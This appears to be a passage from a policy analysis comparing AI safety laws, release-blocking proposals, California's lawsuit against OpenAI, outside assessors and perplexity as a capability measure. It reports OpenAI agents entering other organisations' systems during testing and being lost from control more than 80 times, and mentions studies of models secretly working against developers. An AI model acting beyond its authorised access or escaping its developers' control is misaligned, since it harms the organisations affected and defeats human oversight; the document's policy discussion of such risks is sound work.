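| Law | Sets a cyber capability level | Requires companies to set one | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | No | Yes, for companies that sign the code | Yes, held by the European Commission |
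| California's SB 53 | No, but gives harm figures | Yes, for large developers | None specified |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No, but gives harm figures | Yes, for large developers | None specified |

The European code treats cyber offence as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The risk is that a model significantly lowers the barriers for attackers or increases the damage they can do, for example by automating the discovery of flaws. Signatories define their own risk tiers, based on what a model can do, and commit not to proceed if they find the risk unacceptable. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding and lets the Commission order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

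SB 53 is the first American law to regulate developers of frontier models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incidents it covers include cyberattacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This is close to the autonomy in OpenAI's Critical level, but the $1 billion threshold is at least a hundred times lower than the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The clause wouldn't cover a model that helps a team of human hackers at every stage.

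California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes their own thresholds, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow it. This gives a company that has promised to pause a legal reason to do so, but also a reason to promise less next time. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and takes this as proof that a company can submit one document for the law and follow another "for real".

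New York came closer to giving the state power over releases. A bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law instead follows California's approach of requiring published frameworks and incident reports.

### Should a government be able to block a model?

An official test can't stop a release unless someone has the power to act on a bad result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposed American framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but wouldn't let it block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The review concludes that the requirement would have real force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. This is a serious problem for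 cyber tests, since AISI took five months to build a single hardened range.

Amodei wants regulators to be able to stop any release, training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk. Under his November proposal, as described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for cyber and other dangers. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds that companies couldn't cross without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei proposes no figures for them. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days, which the agency could extend, before using a much more capable model to help build its successor.

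Such a law would stop a covered company from gaining an advantage by ignoring a pause that binds its covered competitors, but it might not cover every relevant developer. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would apply only to developers that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A small company could therefore adapt an open model for hacking and reach a cyber threshold without meeting the financial conditions. American law also has limited reach over foreign companies that publish their weights abroad. To address this, Amodei proposes coordinating with China on safety while restricting its access to advanced chips.

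Some legislators want a ban instead of thresholds. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI that is too powerful for humans to control. A ban gives companies less room to argue that their safeguards are sufficient, but it would still need a definition of "too powerful" and a test for it, which raises the same problems as setting a capability threshold.

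### California's suit against OpenAI

A court can also order a company to change its conduct after an incident, without assessing a model's capability level. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. He also claims that its unsafe development and testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms a community or a considerable number of people. No court has ruled on either claim.

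The suit would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. The court orders and lost profits would probably matter more than the civil penalties. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, though it might count violations differently.

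Capability ratings could still serve as evidence in such cases of what a company knew. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports Bonta's allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. A company that has rated a model High can hardly claim that it didn't know the model could hack. This gives a cautious company a reason to secure its tests before running them, but it may also lead a less cautious one to avoid the rating or keep fewer records.

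A ruling against OpenAI would bind only OpenAI. The company told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. But if Attorney General Bonta won, other companies with similar testing practices would have reason to expect similar suits.

### Can outsiders tell whether a company has paused?

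Companies are more likely to honour a joint pause if they can check that their rivals have stopped. At present they mostly have to rely on one another's announcements. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its delayed training run, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security work is good enough for the run to start. The company did disclose a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. That makes the delay more credible, but it doesn't let competitors check whether the run is still on hold.

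Assessors who work inside a company could check whether it has paused development. According to WPXI, METR has already examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. An assessor with enough access to measure the pace of development could probably also tell whether it had stopped.

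OpenAI's first arrangements don't go that far. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and linked these agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training.

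thezvi argues that OpenAI's terms for its assessors fall well short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. The projects are short, the assessors have no access to the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Most importantly for a pause, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. To verify a pause, an assessor would need a list of all large training runs, records of computing use, and permission to tell other companies whether the work had stopped.

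### Would perplexity register cyber ability?

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would replace each company's own levels with shared ones. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI suggests that the evidence for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do. The proposal also includes changing limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. OpenAI favours measuring capability with perplexity alongside other tests.

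Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text it hasn't seen. OpenAI reports its logarithm, which is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

where N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

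In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives perplexity scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. He writes that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged once scores fell below 0.8, and he expects more new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. He argues that ordinary benchmarks become outdated, while progress on perplexity continues to lead to abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure perplexity right after a model's initial training, before they turn the model into an agent.

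But Pachocki acknowledges that it wasn't clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those scores. A regulator could not have worked out a cyber threshold of 0.8 from the harm it wanted to prevent, and it has no better way to tell what a score of 0.70 would mean for hacking.

Perplexity also misses much of what makes a model good at hacking. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores almost tripled in the last months of that period, and an alarm based only on perplexity would probably have missed the rise. Pachocki himself acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without reducing its perplexity. Larger token budgets do the same.

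Scores are also hard to compare between companies. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI calculated its figures on its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Developers also divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft avoided both problems by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, with OpenAI's permission, and dividing the text into tokens the same way. The model scored 0.819, which Microsoft described as similar to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol's score was also slightly above 0.8, a limit of 0.8 would have let Sol through, although Sol took part in the Hugging Face breach.

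Perplexity would therefore work better as an alert threshold than as a capability threshold. A sharp fall could require a developer to run its hardest cyber tests and strengthen isolation before continuing training. The developer would have to run the cyber tests even when perplexity hadn't changed, because new tools or further training can also make an existing model more dangerous.

Even with a perfect measure, someone would have to enforce the limit. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers might agree on a maximum yearly rate of progress, backed by a new international organisation. OpenAI's 2026 proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits and what role governments should play, and Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. One of those details is whether open-weight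 developers would take part. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI wants discussions of international standards to cover both open and closed models. If the final agreement covered only closed models, it could stop members from undercutting one another, but the length of any pause would still depend on how quickly open models caught up.
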